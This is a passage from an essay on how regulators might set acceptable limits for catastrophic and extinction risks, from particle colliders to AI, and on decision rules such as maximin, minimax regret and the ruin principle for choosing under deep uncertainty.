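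Kent's two arguments give quite different limits. One expected death over a ten-year run is equivalent to a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, some 16,000 times the limit he derives from nuclear waste. The comparison with certain deaths relies on a judgement that almost everyone shares. The nuclear waste argument also depends on the rule for nuclear waste being typical of how societies treat risk, and other industries have looser rules.

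### Benefits, progress and asteroids

Of the objections Kent lists, the most obvious is that he counts the harm a risk could do but leaves out the benefits of taking it. He thinks this is partly fair. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with 120 certain deaths, because anyone who says the government would have refused that experiment has already taken the value of the physics into account. But it does weaken the case for the 10⁻¹⁵ limit. A collider might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the probability of that may not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. (It might also lead to a discovery that kills many people.) Even if the benefits make a risk worth taking, they don't show that it is negligible, which is what the physicists had told the public.

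An article in Scientific American applies the same objection to AI. It argues that shutting the technology down makes sense only if people care little about its benefits, and that they shouldn't give these up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". If a life is valued at $10 million and only the eight billion people now alive count, a project worth $8 billion breaks even at a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction, and one worth $8 trillion at 1 in 10,000. The objection therefore succeeds against setting a single limit for all actions. But even a risk that sounds tiny needs a very large gain to justify it, and the break-even probability is lower still if future people count. This arithmetic would also let a laboratory cause 120 deaths for a gain of $1.2 billion. Governments accept some deaths when they build roads, but the people at risk on a road also use it, while few of the people a collider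 might kill have any stake in its results.

Kent also considers the complaint that limits like his would stop progress altogether. He replies that regulators already use limits of one in a million quite widely, and that nobody has shown it to be impossible to lower the chance of a particular catastrophe by many orders of magnitude. He thinks more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have reduced the bounds at RHIC a great deal. He accepts that stricter limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. People would have to reconsider a policy that proved impossible to apply consistently, but he calls it premature to worry about that without specific examples. His answer is good for a limit like one in a billion but poor for 10⁻²², because of problems with evidence more than with progress.

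Other critics say that people value things besides survival. People climb mountains and smoke despite the danger, so perhaps humanity too should not let small risks spoil its life. Kent finds this arguable, but he notes that public policy counts lives because people seem to value them more widely than most other things, and he sees no consensus on a substitute. The analogy is also weak because a laboratory would be risking everybody's life, while a climber risks only her own.

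The last objection on Kent's list is that nature already exposes everyone to larger risks. His impression was that many thoughtful people find some version of this argument reasonable and many others find it irrational. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive, the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 10⁻⁹ a year, or, in a stricter version, very much smaller. Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a way to justify the collider bounds. Dar and colleagues' main bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so it narrowly fails even the lenient version.

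Kent thinks the existence of one danger is no reason to add another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk could not justify their deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids. If they succeed, experiments that passed the asteroid test the year before would fail it. If astronomers instead found that impacts were ten times as common as they had thought, experiments ten times as dangerous would pass. The test therefore fails as a justification, but it is still a useful yardstick, because a risk far below the natural one makes little difference to how long humanity can expect to last.

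### Limits that regulators already use

Several industries have numerical limits on risk, though few use the same measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figures for aircraft and British nuclear plants, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives the figure for American reactors.

| Activity | Event | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plant | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Per plant, per year |
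| American nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor, per year |
| American dam | Failure that kills 10 people | 1 in 10,000 | Per dam, per year |
| American dam | Failure that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a million | Per dam, per year |
| Ordinary American building | Sudden structural failure with widespread damage | 7 in 10 million | Per building, per year |
| American bridge | Structural failure | About 1 in 4,300 | Per bridge, over 75 years |
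| American airliner | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | Per flight-hour |

The limits cover different periods, which affects how strict they are. At a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year can have about a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year, so the limit is less strict than it looks next to one in a million. The limits also cover different events. A damaged reactor core may kill nobody, and American regulators have a separate goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to people's other risks of accidental death.

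The two dam entries come from a limit that falls as the number of deaths rises. Engineers draw it as a sloping line on a chart of permitted probability against deaths, with both axes logarithmic. The dam figures follow a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year, which the US Bureau of Reclamation has used, so ten times as many deaths means a tenth of the permitted probability. At eight billion deaths, the same limit would be about 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ a year. This is more than a hundred times looser than Kent's 10⁻¹⁵, although he and the dam engineers scale risks in the same way and differ only in their starting point.

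A regulator who is especially averse to large disasters can draw a steeper line. Suppose she again allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing ten people, but cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. At eight billion deaths, she would permit a probability of about 10⁻²², the same as Kent's strictest limit, although she has given no weight to future generations. Engineers drew these lines for accidents with perhaps a few thousand victims. Small differences in slope hardly matter at that scale, but they greatly change the permitted probability when someone extends the line to a million times as many deaths.

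Many regulators add a rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In Britain, a nuclear risk above the upper figure is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and one below the lower figure needs little further attention. In between, the operator must keep looking for ways to reduce the risk and must adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. A fixed limit alone gives a laboratory no reason to reduce the risk further once it complies. Suppose a year of extra theoretical work would cost $50 million and cut the chance of extinction from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. That would save 72 expected lives, worth $720 million at the American rate, so ALARP would require the work even if 1 in 100 million was already within the limit. The limit is still needed, because an operator could satisfy ALARP while leaving a large risk in place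 if reducing it were very expensive.

### Stuart Russell's one in 100 million

AI developers have mostly not adopted limits like these. They use capability thresholds, under which a company promises extra safeguards once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these thresholds with the explicit probabilities used in the nuclear industry. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), safety researchers never answered the question "How safe is safe enough?", and promoters of AI used arms-race reasoning in place of an answer.

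Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said that the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He wanted the risk to be comparable to the background risk from asteroids, or lower. He gave this figure in December 2025 in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

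Elsewhere he derives the figure from nuclear safety. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he started with an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year. Extinction is worse, so he said its limit had "got to be" between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which is 10 to 100 times lower. At a conference in Munich, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he started from one in a million for a meltdown and still arrived at one in 100 million for extinction, which is 100 times lower.

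Neither factor is nearly as large as the difference in deaths. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, so scaling one in ten million down in proportion would give 10⁻¹³. Russell's figure is therefore lenient by the standards of the industries he compares AI with, and the asteroid comparison probably supports it better than the nuclear one. Kent's criticism of the asteroid test also applies to Russell's figure, since a risk of one in 100 million a year means 80 expected deaths a year. Russell also told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be "zero", which no developer could demonstrate.

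Whitworth compares the figure with much larger ones from inside the industry. He lists 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 20% from Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. These estimates don't all refer to the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly". The cleanest comparison is with Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

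A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. Russell himself said "100,000 to a million times too dangerous" in the interview with Whitworth, but gave a factor of ten million in Munich. Dividing 10% directly by one in 100 million gives ten million, but this compares a total risk with a yearly one. Spreading the 10% over a century gives 100,000.

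Nobody can calculate these risks. Russell told the lawyers that putting a percentage on the danger is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. But even if Hubinger's figure is a thousand times too high, the risk is still about a thousand times Russell's limit and ten billion times Kent's 10⁻¹⁵. The choice between those limits could decide whether a collider runs, but it makes no difference to AI unless its developers' risk estimates are too high by many orders of magnitude. The benefits objection is a better defense of AI, since Jones found that society might accept a risk of 2% or even 33% in return for very fast growth, depending on how much people value extra wealth. A defender could also argue that any one model adds only a small part of the total risk, but that may be true of every model even if the total is unacceptable.

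### The same small risk, many times over

A limit on single actions says little about how much danger they add up to. If each of n independent actions has a probability p of total loss, the chance of surviving all of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Taking a 0.1% risk of ruin 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of ruin. If n actions each carry a probability p of ruin, and n × p is well below one, the total chance of ruin is roughly n × p, so doubling the number of actions doubles it. Suppose the limit is a one in 100 million chance of extinction per project, and a thousand projects a year just meet it. After a century, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths, even though every project complied with the limit.

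Physicists have also made mistakes about what probability is acceptable. In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues described Dar and colleagues' bound on the risk from RHIC as 10⁸ times lower than safety required. Kent calculated that if the risk had been 10⁸ times the bound, RHIC would probably have destroyed the Earth within five years.

The formula assumes that the actions are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that killer strangelets are physically possible, and that if they are, a collider's first run will make one. A thousand runs then carry a total risk of 0.1%, the same as one run, because surviving the first shows that the rest are safe. Adding up the risks can overstate the total, as it would here, but can never understate it.

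An authority can limit the total risk by setting a shared budget for everything it permits over some period, with each project using up part of it. Suppose the budget is one in a million for a century, or 8,000 expected deaths, and the authority expects fifty applications. An equal share is 1 in 50 million, which one collider would use up if its risk were at Dar and colleagues' bound. Splitting a project into a thousand stages that each look harmless no longer helps the developer, because all the stages draw on the same budget.

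Giving every project an equal share of the budget is simple but wasteful, because some projects are worth far more than others. The authority could instead favour those with the most benefit per unit of risk, though it would have to reserve some of the budget for unforeseen proposals. First come, first served would be worse, since a trivial experiment in the first decade could use up the budget needed for a vaccine in the fifth. National budgets also add up. If 200 governments each adopted this one, together they could permit a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction in a century.

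How to treat existing dangers is less clear. If Ord is right that the risk over the coming century is one in six, it exceeds any sensible budget before the authority approves anything. The authority could refuse every new project until the other dangers fall, but that would penalize projects for risks they didn't create. A budget that covers only newly permitted actions is more practical.

### Limits that nobody can show are met

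A limit on the true risk is useful only if a regulator can tell whether an action meets it. If she has two independent safety arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the chance of catastrophe when both fail is also one in a thousand, she can show only that the risk is about one in a billion. She would need four such arguments to reach Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ and seven to reach 10⁻²², which is probably more than anyone has for any claim in physics.

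Aircraft designers can work to a one-in-a-billion limit on the probability of catastrophic failure because they know how often parts fail and can install two or three of each important one. Airlines then fly millions of hours and find out whether the calculation was badly wrong. An unprecedented experiment has no component failure rates from which to calculate the risk, and a total catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the estimate.

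Requiring the probability of catastrophe to be no higher than 10⁻¹⁵ therefore amounts to a ban. A regulator might accept that for an experiment that satisfies only curiosity, but she would do better to ban it openly. If she insists on the limit, laboratories will find ways to produce estimates that meet it. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage artificially low estimates. A figure like Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider would pass easily because it leaves out the chance that the safety argument is wrong.

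Koessler and colleagues still think limits are worth having, because a limit makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after it has seen its own results. For the same reason, Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable bounds well before any experiment, with experts who had no stake in it. But because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies let a limit inform a decision without settling it, and use it mainly to choose requirements that are easier to check. American nuclear regulators already work partly in this way. For a collider, a limit of one in a billion could become a requirement for two safety arguments that share no important assumption and have each survived hostile review by people the laboratory does not employ.

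## Choosing when no probability can be given

A regulator can't apply a limit of one in a billion if she can't tell whether the chance of disaster is nearer one in ten or one in a trillion. She is then deciding under deep uncertainty. Decision theorists have proposed rules that don't require probabilities, but two of the best known lead to opposite choices in a small example of Hansson's.

### A dying lake

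The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities can add a large amount of iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron acetate will save the lake and that it will die otherwise. Others think the lake will recover by itself, and a third group thinks it will die whatever anyone does. Everyone agrees that the treated water would harm land animals that drink it, but that this would be less bad than the death of the lake. The encyclopedia scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, so a lake that dies after treatment scores −17.

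| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin compares the worst results. Since −12 is better than −17, the authorities should do nothing.

Minimax regret compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. If the treatment would have saved the lake, doing nothing scores −12 instead of −5, a regret of 7. If the treatment is unnecessary or useless, adding it gives a regret of 5. Under this rule, the authorities should choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which is adding the iron acetate.

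Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly cautious answer, because adding iron acetate could lead to the worse outcome. But that answer depends entirely on the case where the treatment fails. Even if the lake's death scored −1,000, maximin would still recommend doing nothing, because a failed treatment would score −1,005. Maximin never recommends giving something up for protection that might not work, which is a serious fault in a rule for preventing catastrophes. Minimax regret recommends the treatment whenever the lake's death scores worse than −10. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret partly for this reason, and because it gives some weight to the benefits that a precaution sacrifices.

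Minimax regret has its own fault: adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes a drastic treatment that would score −20, −20 and −6 in the three cases. Its greatest regret is 20, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But with this treatment available, adding iron acetate falls 11 short of the best result in the case where the lake would otherwise have died. The greatest regret from doing nothing is still 7, so the rule switches to doing nothing. A developer could exploit this by padding an application with alternatives that nobody wants.

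The authorities might not need either rule. Treatment gains 7 if the first group of scientists is right and loses 5 otherwise, so it has positive expected value if that group has more than a 5 in 12 (about 42%) chance of being right. The authorities may be able to judge whether the chance is above that even if they can't give an exact probability.

### Gardiner's four conditions

Few people defend maximin as a general rule. If one option scores 7 or 6 and another scores 15 or 5, maximin picks the first because its worst score is higher. This gives up a possible gain of 8 points to avoid a possible loss of 1, which makes sense only if a score of 5 is far worse than a score of 6. Maximin can also fail to choose between options when either could end in extinction. An asteroid might kill everyone whether or not a regulator permits a collider, so both options have the same worst result.

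Gardiner's version avoids many of these problems by limiting when the rule applies. He took most of his conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. Gardiner recommends maximin when:

1. nobody can give reliable probabilities;
2. the decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
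3. the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes; and
4. the threats are realistic.

He illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the shooting is, taking the first gamble for an extra $50 seems foolhardy.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions, which makes continuing to burn fossil fuels a good test. The climate is so complicated that the size and timing of the damage are uncertain, and the threat of catastrophic damage is realistic. He argues that the remaining condition holds because the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilising emissions.

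Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, finds this last claim implausible. A government that followed maximin would spend a great deal immediately, and higher energy prices would probably cause unemployment and poverty. People care about those losses. The condition about probabilities is also doubtful, since scientists may be able to estimate a range for the probability of a climate catastrophe.

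*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) accepts that the danger is real and urgent but doubts that Rawls's reasoning applies to it. Rawls imagined one decision-maker with two well-defined options. A real government that cuts emissions sharply may lose the next election to one that does nothing, or drive polluting industries abroad. Nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like or how to build one in time. The cautious option therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum outcome, even though Gardiner's second condition assumes it does.

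A collider fits the conditions better. An authority can refuse permission, and most people, though not physicists, would lose little they care about. The main dispute would be over whether the danger is realistic. But the rule adds less when the conditions already make the decision easy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that many rival rules agree with maximin in Gardiner's special case, so the rule provides little guidance once precautions require large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule could capture precaution. It compares precaution to navigation, where different practices suit different stages of a voyage.

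### Sunstein and the lost miracles

Sunstein once had more sympathy for worst-case rules. *Laws of Fear* (2005) describes maximin as appealing under uncertainty. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argued that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gave three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions because the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. The first two reasons concern human error, so they support extra caution even when the probabilities are known.

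Sunstein's 2024 article still argues that deep uncertainty exists. The economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. He also rejects the common complaint that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, because it assumes the chooser knows that a bad outcome is improbable, which she doesn't know under deep uncertainty.

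But he thinks complete uncertainty is rare, and a range of possible values is often enough to decide. Suppose a new technology would cost society $500 million and its benefits lie between $600 million and $500 billion. A regulator needs no probabilities to see that she shouldn't ban it. This method fails when the possible costs range from nothing to human extinction and the possible benefits are just as uncertain.

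In such cases Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. For example, a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it. If society can easily bear a $10 million loss, the ban is a mistake even though nobody knows the probabilities. Sunstein warns that a regulator who eliminates the worst case may also eliminate "miracles", extraordinarily good outcomes from the same technology. With AI, he expects that eliminating the worst cases would also sacrifice enormous gains in money, health and safety.

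Maximin can also use up resources that people need elsewhere. Suppose a society faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty less severe but still terrible hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on preventing the first catastrophe, it has nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require giving up too much. That rules out a ban on the $2 billion technology and supports refusing a dangerous experiment with trivial benefits. If a technology might bring either a miracle or extinction, the answers to his two questions favour opposite choices, and he says that choosing takes judgement that decision theory can't supply. He thinks strong protective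 measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

### Precaution only against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their principle on the kind of harm an action could cause instead of the size of its benefits. The principle covers only "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. Under it, anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin must show with near-certainty that the action is safe. The principle applies only when the harm can spread and its distribution has a fat tail. Other risks call for ordinary risk management.

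They answer the charge that precaution would stop people from crossing the road by pointing out that a pedestrian's death, though terrible, doesn't kill everyone else, and that others may learn from the mistake.

Taleb and colleagues argue against taking even small risks of ruin because these add up when repeated, so a gambler who keeps taking them eventually loses everything. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That follows if the bets go on forever at the same odds, but humanity can't repeat anything forever. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a one-in-a-trillion yearly risk adds up to only about 0.1%. The argument therefore supports a strict limit on total risk better than a ban on every small risk.

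They also treat the harm as infinite because it lasts forever, which has the same problem as Johnson's infinite loss from a collider disaster. They count natural variation as practically safe because life has survived billions of years of it. That record is weak evidence, though, because of the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described.

The principle does not cover nuclear power on a small scale. A meltdown can do great harm, but the damage is far from global, and scientists have studied the dangers extensively. Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm grows faster than exposure, just as a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as much as a fall from one. A few reactors are therefore much less dangerous than their share of a huge programme would suggest. The principle might apply to nuclear power on a very large scale, though Taleb and colleagues don't say how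 large.

Taleb and colleagues argue that the principle applies to genetically modified crops even in small amounts, because plants reproduce and spread. Once an engineered plant has crossed with wild relatives, nobody can separate them. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified, so a hidden danger to health could affect nearly everyone. Traditional breeders also altered crops, but Taleb and colleagues argue that the breeders' mistakes tended to die out locally, whereas growers can plant an engineered variety over huge areas before anyone discovers a fault. Their objection is to transgenic crops, which carry genes transferred from another organism.

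Supporters reply that these crops could reduce hunger. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, and note that the United States converted more than 40% of its corn into ethanol, when that corn could have fed two-thirds of a billion people. Golden rice, engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A, also has alternatives, such as ordinary vitamin fortification.

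The Parrott Lab, a plant-genetics group at the University of Georgia, thinks the paper gets the biology wrong. The lab reads the paper as predicting that engineered genes will create a crop so desirable that farmers plant it everywhere, until a disease destroys it and people starve. But no crop variety has ever suited the whole world. Plants need to match the local temperature, soil and day length, and adapting them takes far more than a few genes. Most plant diseases also occur only under particular conditions, and farmers can control outbreaks with chemicals while breeders develop resistant varieties. If a universal crop were possible, conventional breeding could presumably produce it too.

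These are strong objections to the famine scenario, but they don't fully answer Taleb and colleagues, who think analysts can recognise that a risk would spread without knowing exactly what harm it would do. Their case is weaker, however, because the ability to spread is not evidence of harm, and a rule based only on it would fail the plausibility tests that Shue and others propose. Conventional crops also cross with wild plants and cover continents, and Taleb and colleagues themselves worry about planting single crops over large areas.

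Refusing these crops can also do harm. Sunstein says that heavy regulation could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition, and he now finds the crop example badly out of date. According to *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation*, thirty years of excessive caution have significantly limited the sale of genetically modified crops in the European Union and elsewhere. It is still worth asking whether harm from a new organism could spread beyond control, even if Taleb and colleagues gave the wrong answer for crops.

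### Steel's test of consistency

Steel tries to keep precaution from being either trivial or self-defeating. He starts with much the same requirement as the Rio declaration. It excludes methods of choosing that would let scientific uncertainty cause endless delay, but it doesn't select a policy. A regulator can then adjust Manson's three parts (the harm, the evidence and the remedy) to the case, provided the result is proportionate.

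Steel divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

Suppose a company wants to release a self-spreading insect to wipe out a crop pest. If a regulator rejects every option that might cause irreversible harm, she must reject the release, but she must also reject a ban on it, because without the insect farmers might use a pesticide that does irreversible harm. If she instead rejects an option only when there is some scientific evidence of such harm, and she has that evidence for the insect but not for the ban, she can ban the release. She might also be able to require that the company release only sterile insects. If that removes the danger at lower cost, efficiency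 is a reason to prefer it to the ban.

Consistency is a useful check because it requires the regulator to apply the same standard of evidence to the insect and the ban, but it doesn't determine what that standard should be. If there is evidence of irreversible harm from both, she has to find another version of the principle, and several versions might pass the check but lead to different decisions.

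### A formal result against strict precaution

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson's argument assumes a regulator who can compare the value and likelihood of all outcomes, whereas supporters of precaution mostly have in mind cases where such comparisons fail. Values are incommensurable when people can neither rank them against each other nor call them equal.

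Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradictions remain without those assumptions. He proves two results that allow for likelihoods and values nobody can compare, and that require only that the regulator can pick at least one acceptable option from any finite list.

Suppose two experiments each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 0.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of permanent collapse, while the second has a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 0.9% chance of permanent collapse. If extinction is worse, only the second experiment is acceptable. But one strict version of precaution compares only the total chance of catastrophe and excludes the option with the higher chance. The totals here are equal, so it accepts both experiments, which contradicts the judgment that only the second is acceptable. A defender can avoid this contradiction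 fairly easily by ranking catastrophes by how bad they are.

The other result is harder to avoid. Suppose two projects could cause the same catastrophe, one with a 1% chance and the other with a 3% chance. A weaker version of precaution rejects the riskier project if the difference is large enough and neither chance is negligible. Stewart sets this against a very modest claim about trade-offs, that the riskier project is acceptable in at least one such pair. The two cannot both be true, because a single exception is enough to contradict the precautionary rule.

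A supporter of strict precaution therefore can't avoid the conflict by appealing to deep uncertainty or incommensurable values. She must hold that no benefit, even an end to poverty and disease, ever justifies a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe. Some people will accept that when the catastrophe is extinction. The result also doesn't cover choices where nobody can tell which project is more dangerous. Stewart answers that any stronger principle would presumably still have to agree with these versions when people can tell.

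He also describes a rule that keeps some precaution. The regulator collects every assignment of probabilities that the evidence allows. She keeps only the options with the highest expected value under at least one assignment, and from those she picks the one whose lowest expected value across all the assignments is highest.

In the lake example, suppose scientists agree on a 10% chance that the lake will die whatever anyone does, but their estimates of the chance that treatment would save it range from 30% to 60%. Adding iron acetate has an expected value of −6.2 throughout that range, while doing nothing ranges from −4.8 to −8.4. Each option is best somewhere in the range, so both pass the first step. The second step favours treatment because its worst expected value, −6.2, is better than the −8.4 for doing nothing. Maximin recommended doing nothing, so even very rough probabilities have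 reversed the recommendation. If the evidence excluded no probabilities, the second step would be the same as maximin.

However, the first step can discard a safe compromise. If one project yields 10 in some circumstances and 0 in others, a second does the reverse, and a third always yields 4, the third never has the highest expected value. The rule therefore drops it and leaves two options, each of which could yield 0. Someone worried about total loss might prefer the order proposed by the philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors, who avoid catastrophe first and then maximise expected value.

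### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, keeps probabilities but lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. Her example is a student choosing between careers in music and law. Success as a musician is worth 10 to him, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. He has a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law, so music has a slightly higher expected value (1 versus 0.99).

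Buchak thinks a reasonable person could still choose law, since he has only one life to live. In her theory, he weights the improvement from a bad outcome to a good one by a function r of its probability. For an action with one bad and one good outcome, where the bad one has probability p, its value is:

value = u(bad) + r(1 − p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

Here u is the value he places on each outcome. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(x) = x², which gives music a value of 0.1 and law about 0.98. He would then choose music only if success in it were worth more than 98.

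The choice of r matters most for decisions that people make only once. If someone can either take $4 for certain or win $10 if a coin lands heads, the squared function favours the $4. Over many such choices, the flips would almost certainly average about $5 each, so most cautious people would prefer them. A permit that risks total loss is much more like the single flip.

Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Climate policy affects many future people, so on her view it should be very cautious, even if the cost is high and the risk of disaster is fairly small. In her simplified model, a strict policy makes drastic climate change less likely than a weaker one does, but if it happens anyway, people are equally badly off under either policy. Maximin compares only the worst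 outcomes, so it ranks the two policies equally, while Buchak's rule ranks the strict policy higher if the reduction in risk is worth the cost.

For very small risks, her rule is closer to expected value than it sounds. The squared function treats a 10% risk as 19% and a one-in-a-million risk as about two in a million, so the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count as about 16,000. To multiply small risks by a thousand, a regulator would need r(x) = x¹⁰⁰⁰, which would treat a 99% chance of success as less than 1 in 20,000. The regulator could instead give the worst outcome a fixed weight however improbable it is, but that brings back much of what is wrong with maximin.

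The rule also needs probabilities, so it doesn't solve the problem of deep uncertainty by itself. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, a later paper by Buchak, separates two reasons for focusing on bad cases. One is that we can't give precise probabilities and should therefore choose pessimistically. The other is that bad outcomes deserve more weight even when we know the probabilities exactly. A regulator who accepts both could take the least favourable probability that the evidence allows and then give the bad outcome extra weight.

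### When each rule is defensible

Maximin is easiest to defend when an experiment would satisfy only curiosity, nobody can put a useful limit on its danger, and refusing it would remove the threat. It's a poor way to choose between protective measures that might fail. Minimax regret is better for that, as long as the regulator can say roughly how much worse one loss is than another and doesn't let the applicant choose which options are compared.

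The ruin principle suits a technology that reproduces or spreads, when there is already a credible reason to fear global harm and nobody could contain the technology after release. It is then reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator can use Steel's consistency test alongside any of these rules, applying it to the precaution she is considering to check that she isn't demanding less evidence against the technology than against the ban.

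If experts can agree on even a wide range of probabilities, it would be wasteful to ignore it. Stewart's two steps suit a regulator who wants to justify her choice by expected value under at least one credible estimate, and Buchak's weighting suits one who thinks expected value gives too little weight to severe losses. Some experts put the chance of disaster from advanced AI at 10%, but the technology may also bring enormous benefits. A regulator can't use any of the rules to decide on a technology like this until someone has worked out what would be lost by refusing it.

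## Counting the risks of refusal

A regulator who refuses a dangerous technology also puts people at risk. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that a strong precautionary rule like Wingspread's, which applies even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, forbids every course of action, including inaction, because each carries some risk. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. The expense of regulation can also cause deaths, because people who become poorer tend to become less healthy.

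One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in drinking water. The American government was considering cutting the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10. The lower limit would cost over $200 million a year, and it might save as few as six lives a year or more than a hundred. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million to $50 million it costs. By those estimates, the lower limit might also cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Some households might also give up expensive public water for private wells with more arsenic in them. The lower limit might therefore do more harm than good, though Sunstein doesn't say that it would, and under the strong rule that possibility is enough to forbid it.

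He thinks people miss this conflict because they look at one danger at a time. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, and they trust nature more than new technology. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put them in more danger.

Refusal can also have a catastrophic worst case, as in Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle. Suppose a laboratory designs a vaccine that spreads from person to person. The vaccine might mutate into something deadly, but without it a natural pandemic might kill just as many people.

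### Weighing both sides

Defenders of precaution can reply that the two dangers are seldom equal. For instance, someone might favour cutting greenhouse gases because the risks of warming are far greater than those of cutting emissions. Sunstein finds this sensible, but he says it turns the principle into a different one, which requires people to take unlikely catastrophes seriously and weigh all the risks. The paralysis objection does not apply to a regulator who does that. She needs to ask how large each harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how good the evidence for it is.

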